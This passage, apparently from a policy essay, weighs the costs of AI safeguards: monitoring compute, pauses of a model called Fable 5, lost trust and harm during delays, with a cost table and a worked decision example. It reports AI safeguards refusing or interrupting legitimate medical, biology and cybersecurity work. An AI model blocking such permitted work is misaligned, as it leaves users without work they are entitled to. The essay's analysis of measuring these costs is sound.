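The units in these examples are invented and would be hard to replace with real figures. Companies have published a few relevant numbers, including OpenAI's estimate of the extra computing that monitoring needs. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, which had received complaints about refusals, told customers that its updated models would intervene in 85% fewer medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

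Anthropic's percentages don't measure how much the safeguards hindered legitimate users, because they are reductions from an unstated rate. If the old safeguards interrupted one legitimate medical question in ten, an 85% cut leaves about one in 67. If they interrupted one in a thousand, few people would have noticed even before the cut. The percentages also don't show how many of the interventions that disappeared had been mistakes.

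| Cost | What is known | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | OpenAI's estimate of about 20% more computing | Computing records from before and after the change |
| Interrupted legitimate work | Percentage reductions without a starting point | Expert review of a random sample of interventions, with the time each mistake wasted |
| Pauses and late releases | How long some of them lasted | Staff time, idle computers and lost customers, minus the work recovered later |
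| Lost trust | Studies of tornadoes and other hazards | How quickly hospitals install updates after each successive warning |
| Harm during a delay | Mostly guesses | Staged attacks with and without the protective measure |

The cost of a pause is hard to estimate from its length. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days, but some could have used another company's model and others could have done the work in July. Sales that Anthropic lost to a competitor cost the company much more than they cost the country. The same difficulty applies to the delay in Astra's development.

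Lost trust may be easier to measure for AI than for tornadoes. Hospital computers record when staff install an update, so researchers would not have to rely on people's memories. Researchers could compare hospitals that had received a false alarm with similar hospitals that had not, and see which installed updates faster after the next warning.

Harm during a delay is the hardest to measure, because officials see only what happened under the policy they chose. Testers could use the model to attack copies of a hospital's network, with and without the protective measure, and count how often they got in. That would show how much the measure helps against a given attacker, but not how many attackers would try. Developers could also keep old versions of their models and test them later to find when a capability first appeared, which would at least measure latency.

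Until such figures exist, the official can check which guesses affect her decision. Suppose she knows only that the harm would be between 20 and 180 units. The small step is worthwhile above 10% if the harm is 20 units and above about 1% if it is 180, so at 50% it is worthwhile across the whole range. The full pause is never better than the small step if the harm is 20 units, but it is better from 21% if the harm is 180. At 50%, the pause becomes the better choice when the harm reaches 76 units, so she should spend her time finding out whether the harm is likely to exceed that figure.
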